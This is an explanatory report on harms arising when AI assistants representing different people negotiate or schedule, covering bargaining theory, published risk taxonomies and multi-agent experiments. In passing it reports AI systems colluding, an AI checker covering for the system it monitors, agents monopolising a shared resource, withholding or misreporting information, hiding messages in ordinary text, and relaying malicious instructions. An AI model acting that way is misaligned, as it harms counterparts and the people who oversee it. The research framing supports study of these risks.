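# Harms from interactions between AI assistants representing different users

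## How assistants acting for different people meet

An AI assistant is a program that carries out tasks for somebody, such as writing emails, booking tables, comparing prices and making payments. It is usually built on a large language model, a system that learns from huge amounts of text to interpret and produce language. As more people hand over such tasks, their assistants sometimes deal with assistants working for other people. Researchers in AI safety, economics and law study what can go wrong in these encounters even when neither program malfunctions and each does what its user asked. For example, a sale that both people wanted can fall through, or one of them can pay far too much without noticing.

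### The sale of a bicycle

Suppose somebody has a used bicycle to sell and would part with it for $30 or more. Somebody else in the same town would pay up to $80 for it. Neither has any idea of the other's figure, and both leave the matter to an assistant. The sale might run like this:

1. The seller tells her assistant to sell the bicycle this week for as much as it can get, never below $30, with the handover after six in the evening. The buyer tells his to find a city bike nearby, as cheaply as possible and never above $80.
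2. The seller's assistant writes a listing with an asking price of $75. The buyer's assistant finds the listing, looks up what similar bicycles have sold for, and sends a message offering $45.
3. The seller's assistant points to the new tyres and comes down to $65. The buyer's assistant goes up to $50 and, a round later, to $55.
4. The seller's assistant accepts $55 and proposes Thursday at half past six, outside the railway station. The buyer's calendar is free then, so his assistant confirms.
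5. The buyer's assistant pays $55 to the online marketplace, which holds the money until the pickup. Each user gets a notification with the price, the time and the place.

*Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, October 2026) describes two agents haggling over a second-hand bicycle as something that may happen soon. Companies already sell tools for most of the individual steps, but programs still rarely handle the whole process for both buyer and seller.

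### Assistant, user, counterpart

Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, define an agent as something that can perceive and act on an environment in a goal-directed and autonomous way. This definition is broad enough to include a robot arm assembling parts. The term "assistant" is narrower and means an AI system that plans and carries out actions, in natural language, on behalf of a particular user. In the article's example, a user asks an assistant to "get me a better mobile phone contract". The assistant would have to fetch a list of contracts, choose one, authorise the switch, cancel the old contract and pay the cancellation fee from the user's bank account.

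The user is the person or firm the assistant acts for, which economists call the "principal". Firms matter here because many of ordinary people's encounters will be with a company's assistant, not another individual's. A shop's automated sales agent, for example, acts for the shop and can bind it. In November 2022 an Air Canada chatbot wrongly offered a customer a discounted bereavement fare, and in February 2024, as Gabriel and colleagues recount, a tribunal held the airline to the promise.

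A counterpart is the other user in an encounter, or that user's assistant. For the buyer of the bicycle, the seller and her assistant are both counterparts.

Many products split a job among several agents that all work for the same user. For instance, an agent looking for a restaurant may have a helper program collect reviews. This setup resembles one where assistants act for different people, but it raises different problems. The agents can lose track of the task or pass errors along, but none of them has a reason to hide a price limit from the others, because they serve one person.

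The other related case is an assistant dealing with a human being. The Air Canada customer, for example, was a person typing to a company's program. A user's assistant can also phone a company's staff. Meta's personal agent, Muse, gained this ability in November 2026 and can call businesses to schedule appointments, make reservations and wait on hold (Bell, 2026, *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf*). A receptionist who answers can notice that something is odd and ask about it. If a restaurant uses its own AI system to answer, the call is between two assistants, and the diner may never find out whether a person or an AI answered.

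### What the two sides can gain

The seller's reservation price is the lowest price she would accept, $30. The buyer's is the highest he would pay, $80. Because his is higher, a sale can leave both better off, with a total gain of $50 to divide between them. At a price of p dollars, the seller gains p − 30 and the buyer gains 80 − p.

| Outcome | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
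| Sale at $30 | $0 | $50 | $50 |
| Sale at $55 | $25 | $25 | $50 |
| Sale at $80 | $50 | $0 | $50 |
| No sale | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If the two care only about price, every sale in the table lies on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. "No sale" lies off the frontier, because both would do better with a sale at $55. An outcome doesn't have to be fair to be on the frontier, which includes sales at both $31 and $79.

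Game theorists, who study decisions whose results depend on what others decide, sort situations by how far the parties' interests agree. In a common-interest setting, all parties rank the possible outcomes the same way. Meeting for the handover is close to this, because if the station has a north and a south entrance and neither person minds which they use, both want only to end up at the same one. In a zero-sum setting, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. The haggling is zero-sum once the sale is certain and only the price is open, since each extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer.

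The buyer and the seller both want a sale but want different prices, so their assistants meet in a mixed-motive setting, one in which interests partly agree and partly clash. Nearly all commerce is like this, and so is much scheduling, since an hour that is convenient for one person may fall during another's lunch break.

The last term, equilibrium, means a combination of plans, one for each party, in which no party could do better by changing only its own plan. Suppose each assistant submits one sealed figure, and the sale takes place at a price halfway between the two if the buyer's figure is at least as high as the seller's. If both submit $55, that is an equilibrium. Asking for more or offering less would lose the sale, and asking for less or offering more would get that assistant's user a worse price. If the seller's assistant submits $80 and the buyer's submits $30, there is no sale,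 but this is also an equilibrium. To make a sale by changing only its own figure, the seller's assistant would have to ask for $30 or less, or the buyer's would have to offer $80 or more, and neither change would gain that assistant's user anything.

An assistant that serves its user perfectly makes the best reply it can to what the other side does. When two assistants both do this, the resulting equilibrium can still lie well off the Pareto frontier. For example, a buyer's assistant and a seller's assistant can end with no sale even when a sale would leave both users better off.

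### How good service leads to a bad result

A more common cause of trouble than sealed bids is that each assistant has information the other lacks and a good reason not to share it.

Say the seller's assistant can name one final price. Past sales suggest to it that buyers' limits lie anywhere between $30 and $150, all equally likely. A price of p then brings a gain of p − 30 if the buyer accepts, and a buyer accepts with probability (150 − p)/120, so the expected gain is

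(p − 30)(150 − p)/120.

The seller's expected gain is largest at p = 90, where an even chance of gaining $60 is worth $30 on average. A price of $80 would be worth about $29.17. The seller's assistant therefore asks for $90. The buyer's assistant declines because it has been told never to go above $80. The bicycle goes unsold, and the two people lose the $50 they could have gained between them.

Neither assistant made an obvious mistake. The seller's assistant chose the best price for its user on the evidence it had, and the buyer's assistant obeyed a sensible limit. The buyer's assistant could have said that $80 was its limit, but the seller's assistant would have had little reason to believe it, because a buyer with a limit of $120 would profit from saying the same thing.

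Completed deals can also leave both users worse off than another deal would have. Suppose that, in the sale at $55 with a handover on Thursday, the buyer would pay an extra $10 to get the bicycle tonight, and the seller would accept the short notice for an extra $3. A handover tonight at $60 would leave the buyer $5 better off and the seller $2 better off. The buyer's assistant never proposed it, because revealing that the buyer was in a hurry could have raised the price. Both users receive a notification of the deal, but neither can tell that it lies off the frontier.

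The frontier of joint gains also depends on whose gains we count. If the town has two bicycles for sale, and both sellers' assistants hold out for $80 instead of undercutting each other, the sellers do very well and may have no complaints, but the buyers pay more.

People haggling in person lose deals for the same reasons. Using an assistant that follows its instructions does not remove those reasons, and neither does making each assistant more faithful to its own user.

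### How common such encounters are in late 2026

Personal assistants that act rather than only answer questions became a mass product in the autumn of 2026. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) describes Muse, which Meta launched in September, as an agent that "books, buys and negotiates" for its user. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said more than 10 million people had used it by October, according to a Fortune headline that ran beside *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI's personal AI assistant race with Duet* (Shao, 2026). Telephone calls are available only to paying subscribers.

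OpenAI's counterpart product, Dots, came out at the end of September. Each Dot runs continuously on its own cloud computer and, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Access is narrower than for Muse. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reported a gradual rollout to Pro, Business Premium and Enterprise subscribers. Anthropic's Claude Duet, which handles chores such as scheduling meetings and checks with the user before acting on their behalf, is at an earlier stage. *Introducing Claude Duet* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a research preview with a waiting list, for paying subscribers in the United States.

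These figures and dates describe assistants rather than encounters between them. When a Muse user buys shoes from a web shop, the assistant deals with a checkout page. The clearest example of a working product designed for different people's assistants to deal with each other is Instinct, from a start-up about a year old. Its assistant has its own phone number, email address and cloud computer. Dotson (2026), in *Everyday personal AI assistant startup Instinct raises $1B at $10B valuation*, described how it coordinates plans with the Instinct assistants of the user's trusted friends and coworkers, exchanging files and preferences until the group has a schedule. Instinct was still in early access in September 2026, and newcomers needed an invitation. Even so, purchases through it were running at over $1 billion a year, about half of them connected with travel, according to 虎嗅网's *个人Agent公司Instinct完成10亿美元C轮融资，估值100亿美元*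 (2026), a Chinese business report. That sum shows how much people entrust to the assistant, but most of it probably went to airlines, hotels and shops, with no friend's assistant involved.

A smaller example is Auri, a free iPhone scheduling app. The App Store's *Auri Assist* entry advertises an "Assistant-to-Assistant network" among coworkers, in which the assistants share only whether a person is free or busy.

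Both products link people who know each other and mostly want the same thing, a time and a plan that suit everyone, so they sit near the common-interest end of the range. Haggling between assistants, the mixed-motive case, was still largely limited to pilots and plans. Anthropic has run two trading experiments among its staff. One was a marketplace in which agents closed deals without asking the people they represented (Anthropic's *Project Deal*), and the other was a book exchange in September 2026 (Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026)). After the marketplace experiment, the company wrote that more commerce between agents was probably "not far" off (quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*).

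By October, AI companies had begun to consider letting personal agents bargain with one another over prices, customer-service disputes and even salaries, according to a Financial Times story relayed by 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese news report. People with knowledge of Anthropic's work told the newspaper that the company was studying norms for these negotiations, including how often an agent should check with its user and how suspicious it should be of an AI counterpart. Anthropic had also explored having users sign a document confirming the agent's task and rules. The company declined to comment, and none of this is a product.

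### Formats for talking and paying

Two assistants from different makers need a shared way to communicate, and ordinary language over ordinary channels is often enough. Instinct's assistant loads web pages and makes phone calls much as a person would, so it can reach anyone with a website or a telephone. Technology companies have also published dedicated protocols, common formats that any developer can build on. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, from April 2025, lets an agent publish a "card" that lists what it can do and lets other agents send it messages and tasks.

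Payment needs more care, because a merchant or bank has to know that a person authorised the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from September 2025, handles this with signed records called mandates. A mandate can specify the exact basket and price the user has approved, or set limits within which the agent may buy later, while the user is away. In the same month, OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol for purchases inside ChatGPT. The merchant receives a payment token that works only for that merchant and up to a set amount.

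These formats establish who authorised what, but do not specify how the assistants should bargain. Even if a mandate showed that the buyer of the bicycle had approved any price up to $80, the two assistants could still fail to agree on a sale.

### Shops that keep assistants out

Lack of permission is a large part of what holds such encounters back. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026), Pattison, Boulos and colleagues argue that agents should soon be able to search, negotiate and transact across much of their users' online lives, and that the main bottleneck is no longer technical. Websites block agents as "malicious bots", developers find ways round the blocks, and the websites respond with new terms of service and lawsuits. Retailers disagree about how much access to give agents (PYMNTS, *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door*, 2026). At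 the start of the Christmas shopping season, some sites accepted them and others, including Amazon, did not (Marketplace, *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping*, 2026).

Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser can shop on Amazon for its user, alleging that Comet's agent entered the store without authorisation while disguised as an ordinary browser. A federal judge in San Francisco blocked the agent. In July 2026, Pattison and colleagues interpreted the order as the beginnings of a rule that agents need permission from both the user and the platform.

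On August 4 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, threw out the order. According to *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Manchon, 2026), the court reasoned that the agent acts only when its user tells it to, so "it is the user who 'accesses' Amazon's computers". The court declined to rehear the matter in September, and the underlying case continues.

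Pattison and colleagues would go further than the court. They propose that anyone entitled to use a service should ordinarily be free to use it through an authorised agent, and that a platform should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harm, by the least restrictive means available. Amazon's position is that a store may decide which software can access it. If a view like Pattison's prevails, encounters between shoppers' assistants and shops' assistants could quickly become routine, since the products on the shoppers' side already have millions of users. Although Pattison and colleagues firmly favour agents, they concede that many agents acting together may bring their own risks, including collusion and cascading failure.

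## How risk frameworks classify these harms

Collusion and cascading failure both appear on researchers' longer lists of what can go wrong when many AI agents interact. Two of these lists are the most relevant to assistants that act for different people. The first is a chapter about assistants in particular in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a book-length 2024 report by Iason Gabriel and many co-authors. The second is a 2025 report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation among people and AI systems. That report covers AI agents of every kind, including trading programs and military advisers.

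### One user or a whole population

Much of the 2024 book concerns the value alignment problem, which is how to make an assistant follow its user's interests within limits such as the law. In *Cooperation*, the book's fourteenth chapter, Hughes, Keeling and colleagues (2024) examine what happens when a whole population has assistants that already do this. They define the cooperative AI problem as how to ensure that agents which each serve their own user affect people's dealings with one another in ways that are good for individuals and for society. The unsold bicycle is a small example of this problem.

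The chapter describes the contrast in mathematical terms, but warns that the first half is a caricature. That half compares aligning an assistant with one user to a constrained optimisation problem, in which the assistant maximises the user's goals within limits set by society's values. For example, the seller's assistant looks for the highest price it can get without lying about the state of the brakes.

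A population of assistants resembles a dynamical system, a set of quantities that keep changing in response to one another. Each party has its own objective, and each one's choice alters what is best for the rest. If one seller's assistant cuts its price, the best price for every other seller in town changes too. The relevant question is therefore which equilibria the whole system settles into and whether they are good ones. Hughes and colleagues point out that answering it takes far more data than studying one user with one assistant.

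They use a story about two friends' assistants choosing a restaurant to identify four things an assistant has to handle, all of which arise in the bicycle sale. The seller's assistant has to understand the situation, including what the buyer might pay. It has to decide what to communicate, such as whether to mention that its user wants a sale this week. It may try to make a commitment, such as offering a price that the buyer's assistant will treat as final. And it can rely on institutions, in this case the marketplace that holds the money until the pickup.

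### The five areas in the chapter on cooperation

Hughes and colleagues then describe five areas, each with opportunities as well as risks.

Under "equality and inequality", the paper notes that richer people can buy better assistants and that assistants work badly where networks are poor. People with assistants may also find it easier to coordinate with each other and come to favour each other over everyone else. The paper suggests that the technology could instead reduce inequality, since software is cheap to copy and billionaires already use the same search engines as people on average wages.

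Commitment means binding oneself to an action in a way the counterpart can see and believe. An assistant that commits faster and more firmly than others will tend to get its way, possibly harming the counterpart, so developers have a reason to compete over this ability. Commitments can also help both sides, because parties who can verify each other's promises can make agreements that would otherwise be too risky.

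In a collective action problem, everybody does best if all cooperate, but each person can gain by defecting while the others cooperate. An assistant that serves only its user's interests will tend to defect, since it lacks the social norms and worries about reputation that hold people back. Developers can build in a rule against shoplifting, but it is harder to write one for whether the assistant should buy a ticket to a fireworks show that its user can see from the street. However, assistants that share information could route their users' cars to reduce congestion for everybody.

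Institutional responsibilities are about how society should respond. The paper describes the spread of assistants as a "wicked problem", which nobody can solve in advance and people have to work through by trying things and measuring the results. It recommends scepticism towards safety claims made before release, monitoring that includes people who don't use assistants, and regulators who could, for example, order a company to withdraw an update.

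Runaway processes are feedback loops that speed themselves up, such as the stock market's 2010 "flash crash". Such loops are hard to predict in a system of many assistants, people and other programs, so the chapter calls for research on spotting them early and for circuit breakers that can stop them. Some loops could be useful, for instance if assistants helped people find new ideas and then learned from those ideas.

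The paper describes its list as "not intended to be exhaustive" and says it uses a few very different points to show how varied the issues are. The areas also differ in kind. Inequality is a harm, commitment is an ability that can do good or harm, a collective action problem is a type of situation, and institutional responsibilities are tasks for governments and companies. A single event could easily belong to several areas.

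### Two questions and three failures

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies risks more systematically. Its unit of analysis is the multi-agent system, a group of AI agents that interact and adapt to one another, whoever they work for. It leaves out risks that could arise in much the same way with a single AI system. It also says little about benefits, as it acknowledges. The Cooperative AI Foundation's February 2025 announcement, *New Report*, presents the work as a foundation for further research and a basis for policymakers.

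The two frameworks are not fully independent, because they share contributors. Edward Hughes, the first author of the chapter on cooperation, is one of the 2025 report's 44 authors and co-led its section on conflict. Gabriel advised on several other sections.

The classification depends on whether we want the agents to cooperate, as in a team, or compete, as in a market. It also depends on whether their objectives are exactly the same, different but overlapping, or completely opposed.

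| Agents' objectives | We want them to cooperate | We want them to compete |
|---|---|---|
| The same | Miscoordination | Collusion |
| Different but overlapping | Conflict | Collusion |
| Completely opposed | – | – |

The bottom row, the zero-sum case in which agents have completely opposed objectives, is empty. Hammond and colleagues exclude the case where we want these agents to cooperate, since cooperation could not make them all better off. By the same reasoning, two such agents have nothing to gain from colluding.

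In the table, "we" means someone looking at the system from outside, not necessarily the users. For instance, the two bicycle sellers whose assistants both hold out for $80 do not want those assistants to compete.

The report defines miscoordination as occurring when agents share a clear objective but "cannot align their behaviours to achieve this objective". The term applies only in common-interest settings, where all the agents agree on the best outcome, and they miscoordinate to the extent that they fall short of it. Two members of a team that wins or loses together are in such a setting, but two agents that each want to win the same prize are not, because each wants a different winner.

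Hammond and colleagues note that people rarely have strictly identical preferences. They think identical preferences are most likely when one user or firm runs several agents on the same task. They also include cases where interests are close enough, such as two self-driving cars on one road, for which the harm of a crash far outweighs anything either could gain by overtaking.

Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any mixed-motive outcome that falls short of the Pareto frontier. This is much broader than the everyday meaning. It includes wars and lawsuits, but also overfishing and the unsold bicycle, where nobody was hostile. They acknowledge that others use the word more narrowly, and say they chose it over "cooperation failure" to distinguish these cases from miscoordination.

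In one of their own examples, which is equally peaceful, an assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. Each user who does this gains a little convenience, but if many do it, nobody can get a table.

Collusion is "unwanted cooperation between AI systems". In ordinary usage, the word suggests a secret arrangement that harms somebody else and often breaks the law. The definition for AI is looser. It may be hard to say that a simple pricing program intends anything, and existing law may not cover what it does. Economists distinguish explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, in which they don't, but this distinction may be less clear for programs that can signal to each other in unfamiliar ways. The definition also covers agents with the same goal whose cooperation harms other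 people. For instance, an AI system that is supposed to check another's work might cover for it instead.

Better AI is also likely to affect the three categories differently. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another, though it may persist in split-second decisions. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, where the agents' own objectives are at odds with the desired result, so more capable agents could make matters worse.

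### Seven risk factors

The triad of miscoordination, conflict and collusion describes how a system fails. Hammond and colleagues separately list seven risk factors, the mechanisms that can bring a failure about:

- Information asymmetries exist when one agent knows something relevant that another doesn't, such as the buyer's limit in the bicycle sale.
- Network effects occur when a small change to one agent, or to which agents are connected, alters the behaviour of the whole network. If many agents run on the same underlying model, they may also all fail in the same way.
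- Selection pressures favour some traits over others, through training and through people's choices about which agents to keep. Training that rewards an agent for doing better than its rivals could make it more aggressive.
- Destabilising dynamics arise when agents keep adapting to one another and enter feedback loops or become unpredictable.
- Commitment and trust matter because an agent that can't make a believable promise may lose a deal that both sides want. The ability to make believable promises, however, also allows believable threats.
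- Emergent agency means that a group has goals or abilities that none of its members has alone. The authors call this discussion speculative, and it is the only factor for which they offer no case study.
- Multi-agent security covers attacks that become possible when there are many agents, such as a malicious instruction that each agent passes on to the next.

The paper describes these factors as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. A conflict might begin because one side lacks information, grow through a feedback loop, and continue because neither side can trust the other's offer to stop.

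Some risks in the report fall under the factors but not under any of the three failure modes. In one experiment, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 news articles. The older GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles and answered the questions from each new version. Its share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. The copies of the model had no conflicting objectives, and nobody wanted them to compete. Small errors accumulated as the text passed along the chain, and the report classifies this problem under information asymmetries and network effects.

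### Inequality and accountability as questions of ethics

Two concerns that matter a great deal for assistants appear in a later part of the report, on implications for AI ethics.

Agentic inequality is the gap between people with strong agents, or many of them, and people with weak agents or none. Hammond and colleagues warn that stronger agents may persuade, out-negotiate or exploit weaker ones. They think the gap could grow as models do more of their computing when used, because people could then pay directly for better performance. They credit the idea partly to Gabriel's 2024 book.

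Accountability diffusion occurs when several AI systems contribute to a decision and it becomes hard to tell which system, or which system's owner, is responsible. The paper compares it to the bystander effect, in which each person in a crowd leaves it to somebody else to help, and calls for ways to divide credit and blame among systems that act together. It covers the related question of who should pay for the damage under governance, and notes that courts have so far decided little about what users and developers ought to expect of an agent.

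In the ethics part, Hammond and colleagues also discuss losses of privacy and fairness that are minor in each system but add up across many. They say that they separate safety, governance and ethics for convenience and that the division is somewhat artificial, so listing a harm under ethics does not mean they consider it less serious.

### A database of published risks

Later schemes sort the same harms in other ways. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) compiles risks from existing lists. Its March 2026 version contains 1,725 entries from 74 documents, each a single risk as described in a published framework. The repository is meant to provide a shared vocabulary, because "privacy" may refer to a model leaking personal data in one framework and to freedom from government surveillance in another.

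The repository classifies each risk by its cause and by the area of life or technology it affects. Multi-agent risks have their own category, but only about five of the 74 frameworks (7%) mention them. Slattery and colleagues suggest that future classifications may need to cover them better.

The classification by cause labels each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the result is intended, and whether it occurs before or after release. The unsold bicycle and a single chatbot's mistake about a refund policy would presumably both count as unintended results of AI decisions after release. The labels do not include how many AI systems took part or whom they served.

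Summaries also leave out much of the detail. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2026), a short account of Gabriel's book, reduces the chapter on cooperation to one line about coordination problems that lead to worse outcomes for society. It has a separate line on unequal access to the technology but omits commitment and runaway processes.

### A list built for experiments

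*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether groups of AI agents fall into harmful patterns without being instructed to. It tests 15 risks in controlled simulations, each with a group of agents, a set task and a measurable sign of failure.

| Category | Risks |
|---|---|
| Incentive exploitation and strategic manipulation | Tacit collusion; monopolising a shared resource; avoiding unattractive tasks; withholding or misreporting information; exploiting an information advantage |
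| Collective-cognition failures | Swaying towards the majority; deferring to authority |
| Adaptive governance failures | Deadlock without an arbitrator; sticking to outdated instructions; failing to seek clarification; dividing up roles badly; abandoning roles when incentives change |
| Others | Overuse of a contested resource; hidden messages in ordinary text; loss of meaning as work passes from agent to agent |

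The categories are based on why a group fails. In the first, each agent does well by its own objective but the group does badly. In collective-cognition failures, agents that aren't acting selfishly reach agreement by following the majority or a leader instead of the evidence. Adaptive governance failures happen when the system has no way to pause, ask a question or settle a dispute.

The researchers tested monopolisation, one entry on this list, by having three agents share one graphics processor, the type of chip that runs AI models. Each agent's job had a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage, so together they needed 30 hours. The first 20 hours cost $30 each, and every hour after that cost $150. An agent that had just finished a stage could move one other agent to the front of the queue while going to the back itself.

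In four of six trials, the agent that went first used this power after its first stage, and it never helped the second agent. When the move was free, the first and third agents tended to take turns. They used up exactly the 20 cheap hours and finished both their jobs, while the second agent could not finish. An $80 fee for each move made such failures less common. In some logs, the first agent's stated reason was to create an ally.

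A simulation like this can show that a pattern is possible and what makes it more frequent, but six trials in an invented queue are weak evidence of how often it would occur in practice. Huang and colleagues also put two rather different situations on one list. Poor division of roles mostly affects teams of agents with a single owner, while tacit collusion on prices requires separate sellers.

### Sorting by who is in charge

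*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Australian government commissioned, starts from that difference. It sorts deployments by the minimum shared governance that the agents can rely on. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations agree on rules for a shared environment, such as a marketplace. In open environments, agents meet over public infrastructure with no central authority.

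Reid and colleagues' framework is meant mainly to help organisations decide whether to deploy agents and which safeguards to apply. Like Hammond and colleagues, they separate risk factors from failure modes, but they also include controls that could stop a risk factor from leading to a failure. The further a system is from singular governance, where one organisation governs all the agents, the fewer of these controls any one organisation can apply. For example, a company can inspect and switch off its own agents but not a customer's.

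*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an earlier paper from the same research group, covers only agents under one organisation's control. Even for those, it warns that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".

In the newer framework, Reid and colleagues assume that an organisation governs at least one of the agents in an encounter. Their framework therefore covers a shopper's assistant that writes to a shop's sales agent, but they do not directly analyse dealings between two consumers' agents, such as the private sale of a used bicycle.

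## Miscoordination: shared aims, mismatched actions

Miscoordination occurs when assistants fail their users even though the users' interests don't conflict. Suppose Ana and Ben want an hour's call this week. Both are free in the same five hours, neither minds which one they use, and each asks an assistant to put the call in the calendar. If the assistants don't communicate and each picks one of those hours at random, they have a one-in-five chance of picking the same one. If Carla has to join and her assistant also picks at random from those hours, the chance that all three match is one in 25.

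Random guessing is an equilibrium here, because if Ben's assistant is equally likely to pick any of the hours, Ana's has no reason to favour one. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) uses randomised equilibria of this kind as the reference point for agents that have no shared signal. Real assistants may well match more than one time in five, because some options stand out, such as the earliest free hour. If both always choose that hour, they match every time. Game theorists call such an option a focal point, an idea that *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that people often solve coordination problems by choosing the option that stands out.

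Assistants that run on the same model may also make the same choice without trying to. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents built on one model started work on a computer game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. This tendency helps when two assistants need to match, but it causes problems when assistants need to differ, for example if hundreds of them all pick the same "quiet" hour at a gym.

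### Why one message is usually enough

Assistants rarely have to guess, because Ana's can write "Wednesday at ten" and Ben's can enter that time in his calendar. Hammond and colleagues point out that when both sides want the same thing, neither assistant has a reason to lie about the time or depart from it. A single message therefore raises the chance of a match from 20% to nearly 100%.

Switching to the other assistant's proposal works only if just one of them switches. If Ana's assistant proposes Wednesday and Ben's proposes Thursday, and each then switches to the other's day, their choices still don't match. A rule that the organiser's proposal stands would prevent this if both assistants follow it.

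### What a message doesn't fix

Two assistants may follow different conventions without knowing it. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this in simulated driving, using models that are now several generations old. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. A version of GPT-4 that can interpret images described each road scene, and the two copies chose what to do. They failed in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. Because the researchers built the clash into the training, the failure rate does not measure how often such clashes occur. The experiment shows that two systems can block an ambulance even when each follows correct rules.

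Assistants scheduling a meeting can also miscoordinate by reading the same message differently. "5/6" means 5 June in London and 6 May in New York. "Half seven" means 7:30 to a British speaker, while the German "halb sieben", word for word the same, means 6:30. Such a message can do more damage than silence, because both users see a confirmed appointment. An assistant can remove the ambiguity by writing "5 June, 10:00 London time", but only if it notices the ambiguity first.

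*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice when they have no agreed code. In its main game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The pair gain 10 points for a correct guess and lose 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch on a lamp with no points deducted, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. They have never agreed what the lamp means. If Bob is as likely to misread the lamp as to read it correctly, using it scores zero on average, while removing the wall guarantees 5.

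Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, recognised that the choice of code was arbitrary but still used "light on" for the cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that "light on" naturally meant a dog. Other agents relied on alphabetical order, which is no safer because "cat" comes before "dog" in English, but "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat) in German. These players could not ask what a signal meant, but real assistants usually can. It is still worrying that the models so readily treated their own code as the obvious one, because an assistant that does this has no reason to ask.

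Calendars can also be wrong. Ben may not have put the school run in his, so his assistant offers an hour when he is busy. Or the hour may be free when his assistant offers it but taken by the time Ana's assistant accepts.

Meetings that depend on one another make this harder. Say Ben needs to meet Ana, whose only free hour is Wednesday at ten, when he is due to see Carla. Ben's assistant has to get Carla's to move that meeting. If it accepts Ana's hour before Carla's assistant answers, Ben may end up with two meetings at ten. If it waits, Ana's assistant may give the hour to somebody else. Small failure rates also compound across a chain of meetings. If each of five meetings had an independent 85% chance of working out, all five would work out about 44% of the time.

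Finally, an exchange between agents may never end. In the messaging system of *Allen* (2025), each agent marks whether its message needs a reply, and the conversation continues as long as both keep asking for one. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a researcher deliberately started an open-ended exchange by telling two agents to answer each other's posts with follow-up questions, and they kept replying for at least nine days. Agents can also deadlock if each sends a question and does nothing until the other answers. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) prevents this with a rule that an incoming message always wakes the agent that receives it.

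### When the users prefer different slots

Now suppose only two hours are left, one on Tuesday and one on Thursday. Ana prefers Tuesday and Ben prefers Thursday. Each values a call at 2 on their preferred day, 1 on the other day, and 0 if it doesn't happen. Ana's value comes first in each cell.

| | Ben's assistant picks Tuesday | Ben's assistant picks Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's assistant picks Tuesday | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
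| Ana's assistant picks Thursday | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Without communication, this game has three equilibria. In two of them, both assistants pick the same day. In the third, the mixed equilibrium, each picks at random, choosing its own user's preferred day with probability p. Ana's assistant expects a payoff of 2(1 − p) from Tuesday, because Ben's picks Tuesday with probability 1 − p, and p from Thursday. Randomising is optimal only if these payoffs are equal, so p = 2/3.

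The call then happens on Tuesday with probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, and on Thursday with the same probability, so it happens 4 times in 9. Each user gets 2/3 on average, less than the 1 that either would get by giving way. Users would do better if each assistant picked a day by tossing a coin, since the call would then happen half the time and each user would get 3/4 on average. But this arrangement would be unstable, because an assistant whose counterpart tosses a coin does best by always picking its own user's day.

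Writers disagree about whether the missed call is miscoordination or conflict. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) classes this game, known as the Battle of the Sexes, as a coordination game and labels the outcome with no match "miscoordination". Under Hammond and colleagues' definitions, it is conflict, because Ana and Ben rank the two days differently and both would prefer either day to no call. However, they also count cases where the parties' aims are nearly identical as miscoordination, which is the more sensible label for the missed call if Ana's preference for Tuesday is slight enough.

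A more practical test is whether one assistant can settle the matter by honestly announcing a time. When five hours are equally good, it can, and neither side minds which assistant does so. In the Tuesday–Thursday case, an announcement works if only one assistant can make it, since Ben's assistant does better by following (1) than by refusing (0). But each assistant wants to announce first, and Ben's could gain by falsely claiming that he is busy on Tuesday. When an assistant can gain from a false claim or a show of stubbornness, the two are bargaining, even though both users want to talk.

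Assistants that can talk to each other seem to miscoordinate less often than they would in the mixed equilibrium. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* gave two calendar assistants exactly opposed preferences over the free slots, with at least three slots open to both. The four models it tested almost always booked the meeting, but on average they accepted times closer to the other side's ideal than to their own user's. In one case, GPT-4.1 accepted the first time offered without checking the calendar, and that time clashed with another meeting.

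### Tests of assistants that plan for different people

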